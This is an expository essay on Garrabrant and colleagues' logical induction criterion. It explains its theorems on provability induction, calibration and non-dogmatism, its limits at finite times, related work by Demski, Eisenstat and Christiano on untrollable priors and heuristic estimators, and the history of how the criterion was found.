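Suppose that A and B can't both be true, and their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents, but "A or B" settles at 60. Each day, a trader can sell a share in A and a share in B for a total of 70 cents and buy a share in "A or B" for 60. Once the deductive process has ruled out "A and B", what the trader owes on the shares it sold always equals what it collects on the share it bought, so it keeps 10 cents a day. By Gaifman's theorem, limiting prices that pass these tests form a weighted mixture of complete theories. This is the main reason for calling the prices probabilities.

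### Believing theorems before anyone proves them

A reasoner could easily get theorems right in the limit by giving every sentence credence 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof arrived. She would eventually believe every theorem but never anticipate one. Demski's procedure already had coherent limits, and Garrabrant and colleagues think the main appeal of logical induction is that its credences become reasonable much sooner.

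"Logical Induction" calls its central result here provability induction. If a program can efficiently write out a sequence of theorems, one for each day, then the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

*Logical Induction* gives the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the theory can't prove this in general. For any particular input n, running the program proves that "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2". Writing that sentence down takes almost no time, but if the program takes 2ⁿ days to run, the deductive process needs about 10¹⁵ days to confirm the sentence for input 50. A reasoner who has learned the pattern by day 50 gives the sentence a high credence that day.

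The proof is another trading argument. Suppose the price of the day's sentence is below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader buys a share on one of those days, waits until the sentence is proved, collects $1, and then looks for another sentence priced below 90 cents. It gains at least 10 cents each time and never has more than 90 cents at risk. It may have to wait 10¹⁵ days between purchases, but the criterion has no deadline. The trader may also not have time to check whether the process has settled its last bet, so Garrabrant and colleagues have it run old checks for a limited number of steps each day and treat the bet as open until one of them finishes. This delays its profits but doesn't stop them.

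The reasoner eventually keeps up with more than one theorem a day. The even-numbered theorems in the sequence are also an efficiently computable sequence, as are the odd-numbered ones. Applying the result to each half gives two theorems a day, and the same argument works for any polynomial rate. Her credences also stay close to 1 afterwards.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas, often without proofs, and Hardy checked them slowly and rigorously. After enough of them had turned out to be correct, Hardy had good reason to trust the next one before checking it. The comparison is slightly inexact because Ramanujan made some mistakes, whereas provability induction requires every sentence in the sequence to be a theorem.

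A logical inductor also learns how sentences are related before it can settle them. The claims that the slow program outputs 0, that it outputs 1 and that it outputs 2 form three sequences. No sequence has to consist entirely of theorems, but exactly one of each day's three claims is true. The sum of their prices must approach $1, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all three together. If exactly three claims in each group of seven were true, the seven prices would have to add up to about $3, even if nobody could tell which three were true.

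### Claims that look random

If nobody can predict which sentences in a sequence are true, the best a reasoner can do is match their frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues consider sequences in which a tenth of the sentences are true and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence with a different frequency. They call such a sequence pseudorandom with frequency 0.1, and prove that the price of its nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents.

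Suppose instead that the price is below 8 cents on infinitely many days. A trader that buys only on those days selects a subsequence efficiently, so by the definition of pseudorandomness, about a tenth of its shares will pay $1. The trader therefore pays less than 8 cents for shares worth 10 cents on average. It limits its losses by never having more than one share's worth of unsettled bets.

The digits of pi at the positions Ackermann(n,n) appear to be pseudorandom, though nobody has proved it. If they are, a logical inductor's price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The price of each particular sentence still goes to $0 or $1 once the deductive process proves or disproves it.

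Savage's rule left open which claims to compare, and a stronger version of the theorem helps with this. Suppose a quarter of the claims on even-numbered days are true and three quarters of those on odd-numbered days, with no other pattern that anyone can find efficiently. Half the claims are true overall, but if they all cost 50 cents, a trader could make money by buying on odd days and selling on even ones. The prices therefore have to approach 25 cents on even days and 75 cents on odd days. The reasoner doesn't need to choose the right comparison, because traders that use a better one will profit until the prices reflect it.

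Calibration is harder to guarantee than it sounds. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster has its own distant digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false otherwise. If the digits are unpredictable, 0.5 is a sensible credence for each sentence. But if the fourth cluster is true, at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far are true. If the fifth is then false, the share of true sentences falls to at most 10 per cent. A reasoner who assigned 0.5 throughout looks badly calibrated both times, although she has done nothing wrong.

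So the calibration theorem comes with a condition. Suppose the day's sentence costs about 80 cents on infinitely many days, and the process eventually settles every sentence. If the proportion of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. If it keeps swinging, it still comes close to 80 per cent infinitely often. For the clusters, Garrabrant and colleagues can show that the prices approach 50 cents, by considering only bets far enough apart for one to settle before the next.

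Calibration alone is not enough, because a reasoner can fake it. If only 70 per cent of the claims she rates at 80 per cent are true, she can raise that share by also giving 80 per cent to claims she knows are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove that no efficient method can pick out a subsequence of claims on which the prices are too high or too low by a steady average amount.

### Claims that nobody can settle

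For an independent sentence, such as the one expressing the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. If the price converged to $0, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share each time the price halved, as in the earlier example. If it converged to $1, a similar trader could exploit the market by selling. This property is called non-dogmatism, and it holds only in the limit, so the price on a given day may still be $0.

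The floor is lower for more complex sentences. If the shortest program that prints a sentence is k bits long, its limiting price is at least some fixed constant times 2⁻ᵏ, so ten extra bits can lower the floor by a factor of about a thousand. Whole theories also have a floor. If the axioms of set theory are consistent, there is a positive number such that, for every n, a logical inductor that starts from pure logic has a limiting credence above that number in the first n axioms together.

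These floors make it safe to add new axioms. As in ordinary probability theory, the credence in A given B is the credence in "A and B" divided by the credence in B. Early prices can push this ratio above 1, as when "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 1. They prove that the conditional prices still form a logical inductor for the theory with B added as an axiom.

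A trader can build a conditional bet out of ordinary shares. Suppose "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 40 cents, so A given B costs 30 cents. The trader buys one share in "A and B" for 12 cents and sells 0.3 of a share in B for 12 cents. If B is false, nobody owes anything. If B is true, the trader gains 70 cents if A is true and loses 30 cents if it isn't, as if it had bought A for 30 cents. So anyone who could exploit the conditional prices could exploit the original ones. One could even start with a logical inductor based only on logic and condition it on more axioms of Peano arithmetic each day.

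Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. But if an efficient method writes out a sequence of programs that all stop, a logical inductor learns to expect by day n that the nth program will stop, even if that program would run for longer than the age of the universe. It also learns to recognise sequences of programs that provably never stop.

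Some programs run forever although the theory can't prove that they do. By non-dogmatism, a logical inductor never becomes certain that such a program won't stop, but it learns not to expect the program to stop within any computable length of time. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the theory can prove that the program doesn't stop within f(n) steps, because the proof only has to trace those steps. By provability induction, the credence on day n that the program stops within f(n) steps therefore approaches 0 as n grows.

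### The scorecard

Garrabrant and colleagues claim the first twelve requirements, concede the next three and call the last two unclear.

| Requirement | Verdict | When or how it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | Met | Every day |
| 2. Coherence in the limit | Met | In the limit |
| 3. Approximate coherence | Met | Along efficiently computable sequences, with shrinking errors |
| 4. Statistical patterns | Met | Along pseudorandom sequences, with shrinking errors |
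| 5. Calibration | Met | In the long run, if the frequency of truth converges |
| 6. Non-dogmatism | Met | In the limit |
| 7. Non-dogmatism about whole theories | Met | In the limit |
| 8. Matching Solomonoff's predictor | Met | In the limit |
| 9. Approximate Bayesianism | Met | Conditional prices inherit the other guarantees |
| 10. Introspection | Met | Along efficiently computable sequences, with shrinking errors |
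| 11. Self-trust | Met | Along efficiently computable sequences, with shrinking errors |
| 12. No Dutch book in practice | Met | Over the whole infinite sequence of prices |
| 13. Gaifman inductivity | Not met | Incompatible with other requirements |
| 14. Efficiency | Not met | LIA is far too slow |
| 15. Targeting claims that matter for a decision | Not met | Prices are not directed at any decision |
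| 16. Counterpossible questions | Unclear | |
| 17. Old evidence | Unclear | |

Logical inductors can't satisfy Gaifman inductivity, because Sawin and Demski's theorem excludes it for any computable procedure with coherent limits. The slow program illustrates this failure. For each input, the reasoner learns to expect an output of 0, 1 or 2, but the claim that this holds for every input is independent, so her credence in it stays below 1. Examples alone can't rule out the complete theories in which the claim is false, because the counterexample in those theories is one of the extra "numbers" that no numeral names.

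Non-dogmatism guarantees only that her credence in the general claim stays above zero. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's limiting credence in the consistency of Peano arithmetic needn't be particularly high. One could say that this hardly matters, because she is still right about every input that anyone could ask about. But a mathematician who had checked a law in every case she could, and still gave it a credence of 0.05, would seem oddly hard to persuade.

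### Is it evidence that so many requirements follow?

Garrabrant and colleagues argue that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning about logic involves, because so many desirable properties follow from this one condition. They compare it to Bayesian probability theory, which is supported partly by the many good properties that follow from avoiding Dutch books. The comparison also shows the limits of the argument, since avoiding Dutch books has all those good consequences but requires logical omniscience.

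A sceptic could object that the researchers knew the requirements in advance and could keep adjusting the definition until it met them, so its success isn't surprising. This resembles the problem of old evidence, and Corfield's calculation about the sliced cone suggests asking how likely a bad criterion would have been to pass the same tests. Passing would prove almost nothing if the criterion had separate clauses for calibration, coherence and non-dogmatism, but it mentions none of them. It also has consequences that weren't on the list, such as the results about halting, and it does strictly better than Solomonoff's predictor when the requirement was only to do as well.

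Still, the ten extra properties are not ten independent successes. Provability induction, for example, is the theorem about pseudorandom sequences with a frequency of 1. Each property rules out a mistake that a patient trader could profit from, so a criterion that excludes such traders was likely to imply many of the properties together. Garrabrant and colleagues also had to turn informal wishes into exact statements before they could prove anything. "About 30 per cent of the claims she gives credence 0.3 should be true" became a theorem about infinite sequences whose frequency of truth converges. That restriction is reasonable, given the clusters, but it makes the theorem weaker than the original property.

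Of the expectations in the scorecard, only computability is fully met on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that there is "ample room to disagree" about requirements that their algorithm meets only in the long run or with slowly vanishing errors. In their shorter paper, they add that how a logical inductor changes its credences isn't very transparent, and that someone may yet find a more principled account of the individual steps. So the argument from many consequences supports the criterion more strongly as a description of where good reasoning should end up than as a guide to how it should proceed.

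The list may also leave out something important. In the comments on Yuan's essay, Corfield asked about the reasons that lead mathematicians to believe a conjecture, especially analogies. Leonhard Euler found the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … by factorising sin(x)/x as if it were a polynomial, long before Karl Weierstrass's theorem justified the step. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, replied that a logical inductor does learn from some kinds of analogy. If a program can efficiently write out two sequences of hard claims, and the nth claims in each are usually both true or both false, the inductor's prices for the nth claims will approach each other, except where a difference makes the predictions more accurate.

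The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies match up claims one by one in this way, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. He suggested that if mathematicians have a repeatable procedure for making creative leaps, then presumably a polynomial-time trader could use it, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' predictions. That is plausible for a procedure that keeps producing successful predictions. But the trader needs a long run of explicit predictions to profit from, and Euler's insight about sin(x)/x was a single case.

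## How much does the criterion settle at any finite time?

The logical induction criterion doesn't fix the price of any sentence on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, if every price in a logical inductor is changed to zero on day 23, so that "1+1=2" and "1+1=3" have the same price that day, the result is still a logical inductor.

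If the market priced "1+1=2" at $0 on day 23, a trader could buy a million shares and be $1 million ahead for good. But exploitation requires gains without limit, and bad prices on one day, or even a thousand days, can add only a fixed amount to any one trader's winnings.

The proof has to account for traders that look at old prices, because a change on day 23 could affect what they do on every later day. Suppose that some trader exploits the altered market. Garrabrant and colleagues build a second trader for the original market, with the altered day 23 prices written into its strategy. It uses these wherever the first trader would look up the prices for day 23. From day 24 onwards the two make identical trades at identical prices, so their winnings never differ by more than a fixed amount. The second trader therefore exploits the original market, which is impossible because that market is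 a logical inductor.

### Asking about the twin prime conjecture today

Suppose a mathematician has been running a logical inductor for 10,000 days, and today it prices the twin prime conjecture at 90 cents. She could change that price to 10 cents and keep it there for the next million days, and the inductor would still satisfy the criterion. The theorems about limiting prices would still apply, but they don't help her decide what to believe today.

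The criterion also leaves open the question Garrabrant and colleagues started from, which was how much Zhang's 2013 proof should have raised anyone's credence in the conjecture. On the day of the proof, one logical inductor might move from 0.8 to 0.85 and another might drop to 0.2. LIA gives a definite number every day, but the number depends on arbitrary choices, such as the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders, and nothing in the criterion makes one order better than another.

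The criterion rules out no prices today, because any finite run of price lists can be the beginning of a logical inductor if the reasoner switches to LIA's prices afterwards. So somebody who watched a market for a thousand years still couldn't tell from its prices whether it satisfied the criterion. Ordinary probability theory doesn't settle today's credence in the twin prime conjecture either, since two people with different starting credences can see the same evidence and disagree without either being incoherent. But the laws of probability do rule out some credences today, such as 0.9 in both a sentence and its negation.

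*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, discusses programs that cooperate with another program only if they can prove, within a time limit, that it will cooperate too. It suggests that a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" would let such a program adjust its confidence before anyone has found a proof. The suggestion is reasonable, but the criterion would allow any price on the day the program has to make its move.

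### Can anyone say how long it takes?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can give, for every theorem, a day after which the theorem's price is guaranteed to be above, say, 98 cents.

No program can take any sentence and any margin and compute a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. With a margin of 2 cents, for example, the price would have to stay above 98 cents. If such a program existed, two searches run side by side could determine whether any sentence is a theorem. The first looks for a proof. The second tries smaller and smaller margins and looks for a day, later than the one the program computed, when the price is still too low. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below $1. If that limit is 97 cents, for example, the price eventually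 stays below 98 cents, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would always finish, so a program could decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible for a theory like Peano arithmetic.

The argument applies to every logical inductor, so neither a faster computer nor a better algorithm would get around it. It doesn't rule out guarantees about narrower classes of sentences, and LIA provides a weak one. The trader behind provability induction buys theorems one at a time when they are priced below 90 cents. If it is the tenth trader on LIA's list and a $5 budget is enough for it, the limit of about $98,000 applies to its winnings. It earns at least 10 cents on each share, so it can buy at most about 980,000 of them. This limits the number of purchases but not the number of days on which theorems are underpriced, because LIA can go on underpricing them while the trader waits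 for a proof.

An alternative to waiting is to define the finished credences directly. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) look for a system of probabilities that covers the whole language of arithmetic and is also, in some sense, accessible. However, several natural proposals lead to probabilities that no formula of arithmetic can define, and so no program can compute. The most natural weaker system gives probabilities that a formula can define but a program still can't compute.

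### Is the criterion too strict in one respect?

A reasoner can fail the criterion by knowing too much. Suppose a market used the limiting prices of a logical inductor from the first day and never changed them. Every theorem would cost $1 and every refutable sentence would cost nothing. (No program could produce these prices, but one can still ask whether they pass the test.)

A trader can exploit this market without risking any money. On day n, it takes n free shares of a false sentence that the deductive process won't refute until later, such as the claim that the slow program outputs something other than 0, 1 or 2 on input n. The shares are worth n dollars that day in some plausible world, so the trader's plausible winnings grow without limit as n increases. The deductive process eventually refutes each sentence and makes its shares worthless, but the earlier plausible gains still count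 under the criterion.

In an online discussion of logical induction, one participant found it troubling that the final prices fail a test that the daily prices pass. A researcher who had worked on the problem replied that this was puzzling but far from damning. The researcher also described an unpublished, weaker criterion that unchanging prices can satisfy. Sam Eisenstat did most of the work on the proof.

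The researcher's main point was that the comparison depends on whether a method must succeed against one deductive process or all of them. The 2016 definition requires a market to succeed against one given process, and in that case the weaker criterion admits more markets than the original. The researcher recalled that the two criteria admit exactly the same methods if a method must succeed against every process, perhaps under some forgotten technical assumptions. On this view the paper emphasised the wrong thing. Somebody who builds a market for a single process can put the theorems in beforehand, so the market doesn't have to learn them. LIA is interesting because one procedure works for whichever theorems arrive.

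If that result holds up, the demand for success against every process matters more than the exact definition of exploitation. But that demand still doesn't determine any of today's prices. If the first million days of LIA's prices were replaced with any others, the method would still succeed against every process, because the theorem about finite changes applies to each process separately.

### A test that works today

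One way to get a verdict at a finite time is to consider only finitely many sentences. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) does this for language models. It takes a finite set of propositions whose logical relations are known and defines exploitability as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee by buying and selling at most one share in total.

If the credences in a sentence and its negation are both 0.9, a bettor can sell half a share in each for 90 cents in total and will owe 50 cents whichever is true, so the exploitability is 40 cents. If both credences are 0.51, it is 1 cent. A language model's credence in a proposition is the probability it gives to an affirmative answer, and this may change when someone rephrases or translates the question. If it does, a bettor can buy at the wording with the lower credence and sell at the one with the higher credence.

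A test for exploitability immediately catches credences of 0.9 in both a sentence and its negation. But a credence of 0.991 that a distant digit of pi is a 7, with 0.001 for each of the other nine digits, has an exploitability of zero. The logical induction criterion can rule out credences like these only if they persist over a long series of digits.

### Revising credences with Bayes' theorem

The reasoner could instead start with a credence in every sentence and apply Bayes' theorem each time somebody proves a new theorem. Her credences on any day would then follow from her starting credences and the theorems she had seen. LIA sets its prices by searching for an approximate fixed point, and no comparable rule determines how far one new theorem should move them.

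In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski showed that this approach can go badly wrong. The simplest version of the result, which he credits mainly to Garrabrant, assumes that a program can compute the reasoner's credences, that they respect the logical connectives, and that she gives no theorem a credence of zero. By choosing which theorems to show her, a "troll" can then push her credence in any sentence she is unsure of as close to 0 or 1 as he likes, without saying anything false.

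Suppose she has credence 0.8 in the twin prime conjecture. The troll looks for a theorem Y to which she gives credence 0.5 or less, given the conjecture. There must be one, because otherwise her credence given the conjecture would be above 0.5 for every theorem and below 0.5 for every refutable sentence. A program could then use her credences to separate the two groups, which is impossible.

Say that her 0.8 consists of 0.4 for "the conjecture and Y" and 0.4 for "the conjecture and not Y". The troll proves to her that if the conjecture is true, then so is Y, which is a theorem because Y is one. This eliminates the second 0.4, leaving 0.4 for the conjecture and 0.2 against it, so her credence falls to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Her odds have fallen from 4:1 to 2:1. With more theorems, the troll can keep halving them, taking her credence to 0.5, then 0.33, then 0.2. He can bring it back up by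 using the same trick on the negation of the conjecture, and he can repeat the whole cycle forever if nobody settles the conjecture.

Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a standard principle of set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. A mathematician who learns this may lose some confidence in the axiom.

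The trick works on sentences that somebody later proves or refutes, as well as on those that nobody can ever settle, so the reasoner may be almost certain of a falsehood until it is refuted. Demski worried less about malicious strangers than about reasoners who mislead themselves by looking at proofs in an unlucky order. He shows that a troll can also lead a reasoner back and forth forever if she updates on the fact that a theorem is provable, rather than directly on the theorem. He had hoped that such a reasoner would do better, because her past self would endorse each revision.

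A logical inductor avoids this problem because its prices converge regardless of the order in which the deductive process releases theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues achieve this without requiring every price change to be a Bayesian update.

Somebody at MIRI suggested to Demski that the reasoner goes wrong by ignoring how the troll selects his theorems. A run of red balls from a ball pit is evidence about the colours in the pit if a friend is drawing at random, but not if he is picking out red ones on purpose. At the time, Demski didn't know how to model this.

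### Eisenstat's prior

Eisenstat found a way, which Demski presented in 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It reuses Demski's process of drawing sentences at random and discarding any that contradict earlier ones, but it checks for contradictions using only the logical connectives, which a program can do. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list as the order in which the reasoner hears about theorems. When the fifth theorem arrives, she updates on its being fifth on the list as well as on its being true.

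She therefore predicts the rest of the list by continuing the random draw among the sentences that are still consistent, however many theorems she has heard. This defeats the troll. Suppose the twin prime conjecture and its negation each have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked in any draw. Until the conjecture is settled, either could come next, so her credence in it has to stay between 0.001 and 0.999. If she starts at 0.5, the troll can halve her odds at most nine times in a row.

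Her credences also converge, and their limits depend only on which sentences she eventually hears, not on the order. Roughly, this is because, for any finite group of sentences that never get settled, she eventually learns every connection between them that she ever will. If the group is large enough, the random draw will very probably settle the conjecture before it reaches a sentence outside the group, so later theorems hardly affect her credence. If she eventually hears every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is a coherent mixture of complete theories.

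Eisenstat's prior has two properties that the logical induction criterion doesn't require. The reasoner's credences respect the logical connectives every day, so she can never give 0.9 to both a sentence and its negation. She also revises her credences exactly by Bayes' theorem. A program can compute the credences to any desired accuracy.

However, she can be very slow to learn from examples. Suppose the random draw treats each basic claim and its negation alike, and she hears that the first thousand programs on a list all stop. Nothing she has heard connects them to program 1,001, so her credence that it will stop is still 0.5. She is like the reasoner who treated the colour of each raven as a separate coin toss. An earlier modification of Demski's process draws programs that print whole lists of sentences, so an infinite list can have a positive probability from the start, as "all ravens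 are black" did when it began at 0.1. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a 2018 follow-up, starts from this modification and looks for a similar change to Eisenstat's prior. Whatever change works, the reasoner's credence on a given day will still depend on the weights somebody chose for the draw.

### Heuristic estimates

Number theorists can already estimate how common twin primes are. About 1 in 230 hundred-digit numbers is prime. If we assume that N and N + 2 being prime are independent events, both are prime in about 1 in 230², or 53,000, cases. But N and N + 2 are either both odd or both even. Half of all numbers are odd, and an odd number of this size has about a 1 in 115 chance of being prime, so the estimate doubles to about 1 in 26,000.

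The next correction is for divisibility by 3. The probability that neither of two unrelated numbers is divisible by 3 is 4/9, but neither N nor N + 2 is divisible by 3 only when N leaves a remainder of 2, which has probability 1/3. This reduces the estimate by a quarter, to about 1 in 35,000. Similar corrections for larger primes change it less and less. If we add up such estimates for numbers of every size, the expected number of twin primes grows without limit, which is a common reason for believing the conjecture.

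In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), then at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, ask whether reasoning of this kind can be made exact. They propose a "heuristic estimator", which would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and return an estimate. It would treat two quantities as independent until somebody supplied an argument that they weren't. The estimate would come from the arguments alone, not from testing a random sample of numbers. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the principle earlier in essentially this form.

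Such estimates can be wrong. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions that Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam gave a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem in 1971. A simple argument of this type counts the possible solutions of aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. There are about M³ ways to choose three numbers of size M. The difference between the two sides is typically of size Mⁿ, so the chance that it is zero is about 1/Mⁿ, and we should expect about M³⁻ⁿ solutions. For n = 4 and above, this shrinks quickly as M grows, so large solutions are unlikely. For n = 3, it stays roughly constant, which predicts solutions at every size, yet there are none. Correcting the estimate requires a further argument based on the structure of the equation.

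The main open problem in the 2022 paper is to find an estimator that accepts the arguments mathematicians consider sound but rejects spurious ones. An estimator that accepted spurious arguments could be as easy to manipulate as Demski's Bayesian reasoner. Christiano and colleagues state coherence conditions that they think any adequate estimator should satisfy, and describe a simple candidate that is inadequate.

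Later work has explored which conditions to impose on estimates. Neyman considers Boolean circuits (networks of "and", "or" and "not" operations). His conditions include that the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and that an estimate should agree with whatever somebody has proved. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it could tell that its estimates for pairs like N and N + 2 were half what they should be, it should already have doubled them. A logical inductor has to remove such steady errors only in the long run.

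A heuristic estimator would also let people focus on one question at a time. Someone interested in twin primes could give it the arguments about odd numbers and divisibility by 3 and see how much each one changed the estimate. Garrabrant and colleagues say there is no obvious way to steer LIA towards a particular conjecture. But they proved that an algorithm satisfying their criterion exists, whereas Christiano and colleagues left open whether a suitable estimator exists. Christiano and colleagues also rely on a bold assumption, the "no-coincidence principle", that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that explains it well enough for the estimator to use. If some striking pattern held for no reason, no argument would bring the estimate into line with it.

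## What made this question answerable?

Most of what Garrabrant used had been available for decades. Ramsey and de Finetti published the Dutch book argument in the 1930s, Solomonoff described his ideal predictor in 1964, and by 1967 Savage had a rule that gives a credence of 0.1 to each possible value of a distant digit of pi. But nobody had an acceptable method until 2016. In the three years before that, Garrabrant and his collaborators seem to have supplied what was missing. They turned two vague wishes into exact tests, found a way to pass each test separately, and then looked for one method that would pass both.

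### From a distant digit to two tests

In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant says that he began in 2013 with a scheme for repairing credences. It looked for sentences whose credences should add up to 1 but didn't, adjusted those credences, and repeated. That December he described it to Abram Demski, whom he knew only from his local LessWrong meet-up. Demski thought it was either wrong or equivalent to his own procedure. They worked on it together, then gave it up because some observations could drastically lower a credence. In August 2014 they visited MIRI, where they discussed what credence to give a claim about a very distant digit. Soon afterwards, Garrabrant proposed what he called the Benford test.

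Benford's law says that in many collections of numbers, about 30 per cent begin with a 1. Mathematicians have proved this for the powers of 3. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) consider a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first is 27, the second is 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of exponents containing more than 7 trillion 3s. Probably nobody will ever know the third number's first digit. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that the only reasonable quick estimate of the probability that it is a 1 is the base-10 logarithm of 2, or about 0.301. A method passes the Benford test if the probabilities it assigns to a leading 1 approach that number for later and later members of the sequence.

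A program could pass by printing 0.301 every time, so they also set a general version of the test. The credences must approach p on any sequence of claims that is pseudorandom with frequency p. A sequence counts as pseudorandom if, for any fast program that selects claims from it, the proportion of true claims among the first m selected stays close to p, within a margin that shrinks almost as fast as 1/√m. The margin is wider for longer programs, because there are more of them and some will find apparent patterns by luck. *Logical Induction* later defined pseudorandomness differently.

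Their algorithm automates the choice of which claims to compare, which Savage's rule left to judgement. To test a candidate credence for a claim, it searches for a short program that picks out a group of claims including that one. The candidate does badly if the fraction of true claims in the group stays clearly different from the candidate, no matter how another short program narrows the group. The algorithm chooses the candidate that does best on this test.

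Garrabrant found his first version, which he calls "really hacky and ugly", in March 2015. He then noticed that its credence in a claim might never settle. The algorithm gives each sentence only one credence, so one checks this by adding more and more double negations to the claim and comparing the credences of the resulting sentences. These approach 1 if the claim is a theorem and 0 if its negation is, but nobody knew whether they converged if the claim was independent. Demski's procedure had the opposite problem, since its credences converged to coherent values but could be absurd until then. Garrabrant next wanted an algorithm whose credences would converge to coherent values and also be reasonable along the way.

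### Two partial successes

In July 2015 he defined an intermediate target, inductive coherence. Its main condition applies to any three sequences of sentences that a program can write out efficiently, if exactly one of each day's three sentences is provably true. The credences in those three sentences must approach a total of 1, even if nobody can yet tell which is true. Inductive coherence also requires the credence in a contradiction to approach 0.

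A reasoner that meets these conditions comes to believe theorems before anyone proves them. Suppose the first sequence consists of theorems and the other two repeat a contradiction. Exactly one of the three sentences is true each day, and the credences in the two contradictions approach 0, so the credence in the theorem must approach 1. Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, showed that a modified version of Demski's procedure is inductively coherent.

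But inductive coherence barely constrains credences about digits of pi, because it allows the same lopsided credences as Dogramaci's rules. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that they have no reason to expect an inductively coherent method to give a probability of 0.1, and that they don't know how to reconcile inductive coherence with their work on frequencies.

In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) addressed a further difficulty, that a reasoner may wait a very long time to find out whether she was right. Suppose she predicts one coin toss once, the next ten times, the next 100 times and so on, and learns each result only after making all her predictions about it. She sensibly gives heads a probability of 0.5 every time. If her penalty is the square of her error, she loses a quarter point per prediction. A gambler who is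 always certain of heads loses nothing when he is right and a whole point when he is wrong.

If the first three coins land tails and the fourth lands heads, the gambler has lost 111 points after 1,111 predictions and she has lost about 278. If the fifth coin lands tails, he has lost 10,111 and she has lost about 2,778. The lead can keep changing like this forever, so a method that trusts whoever has the lowest total will often follow a gambler. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor instead compare forecasters only on predictions spaced far enough apart that each result arrives before the next prediction. The lower bound on losses serves the same purpose in logical induction, because a trader who bets on all 10,000 predictions about the fifth coin has thousands of dollars at risk, and would risk even more on the next coin.

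This method had gaps too. It was guaranteed to work only if one of the forecasters was already making the best possible predictions, and there was no reason to expect its credences in a claim and the claim's negation to add up to 1.

In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant noticed that one condition covered both his goals. If a method fails the Benford test, a certain kind of gambler can get infinitely rich by betting against it. If its limiting credences are incoherent, another kind of gambler can do the same. A method that no gambler with a finite starting stake can beat must therefore pass the Benford test and have coherent limiting credences. Taylor suggested restricting the gamblers to continuous strategies, and the same day she and Garrabrant showed that a market could resist all such gamblers and that this was enough for both goals. The group spent the next six months tidying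 up the theory.

Garrabrant also says that the first method to achieve both goals already had basically all the properties in the final paper, although the researchers had aimed for only those two. If he remembers correctly, this is some evidence against the suspicion that they kept adjusting the definition until it met their list of requirements.

### Which ingredients mattered?

It clearly helped that people agreed on some examples. Garrabrant's group accepted 0.301 as the right answer, so they could tell that their first attempts, over about six months, were failing. The answer also applies roughly where people had already agreed on what a good credence would be. Logical inductors do well on long series of similar claims, but they don't settle anything about today's credence in the twin prime conjecture, on which there was no such agreement.

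Savage had much the same examples, but he lacked an exact account of when a fixed sequence, such as the digits of pi, is as good as random for someone with limited time. Computer scientists developed most of the theory of that kind of randomness after he wrote.

The Dutch book argument gave the answer its form. One reader of Garrabrant's account guessed that the argument had been "somewhere between 'very' and 'crucially' important". But Hacking and Eells had already called for a weaker version, and there are many ways to weaken it. In Garrabrant's account, the betting condition came last, after he had two tests it needed to cover. It had to let gamblers profit from wrong frequencies and incoherent limits, but not from every mistake, or no program would satisfy it.

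Some of the mathematics was also available. Taylor's idea of using continuity came from reflective oracles, an earlier MIRI model of programs that reason about each other. A participant in an online discussion of logical induction wanted defensive forecasting mentioned as a precursor. In this older method, a forecaster chooses probabilities that a given continuous betting strategy can't beat.

Solomonoff's predictor was a precedent for accepting an answer that nobody could use in practice, and the group's standards did loosen in this respect. The 2015 algorithm had to produce its credence in the Nth sentence within a stated time limit, although the limit could be astronomical. LIA has no stated running time. The precedent may also have shaped the method. By November 2015 Garrabrant had a cleaner algorithm that combined many hypotheses, each of which could "sleep" on days when it made no prediction,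 much as a trader can decline to trade. Still, the precedent helps explain why the group counted LIA as a success more than how they found it.

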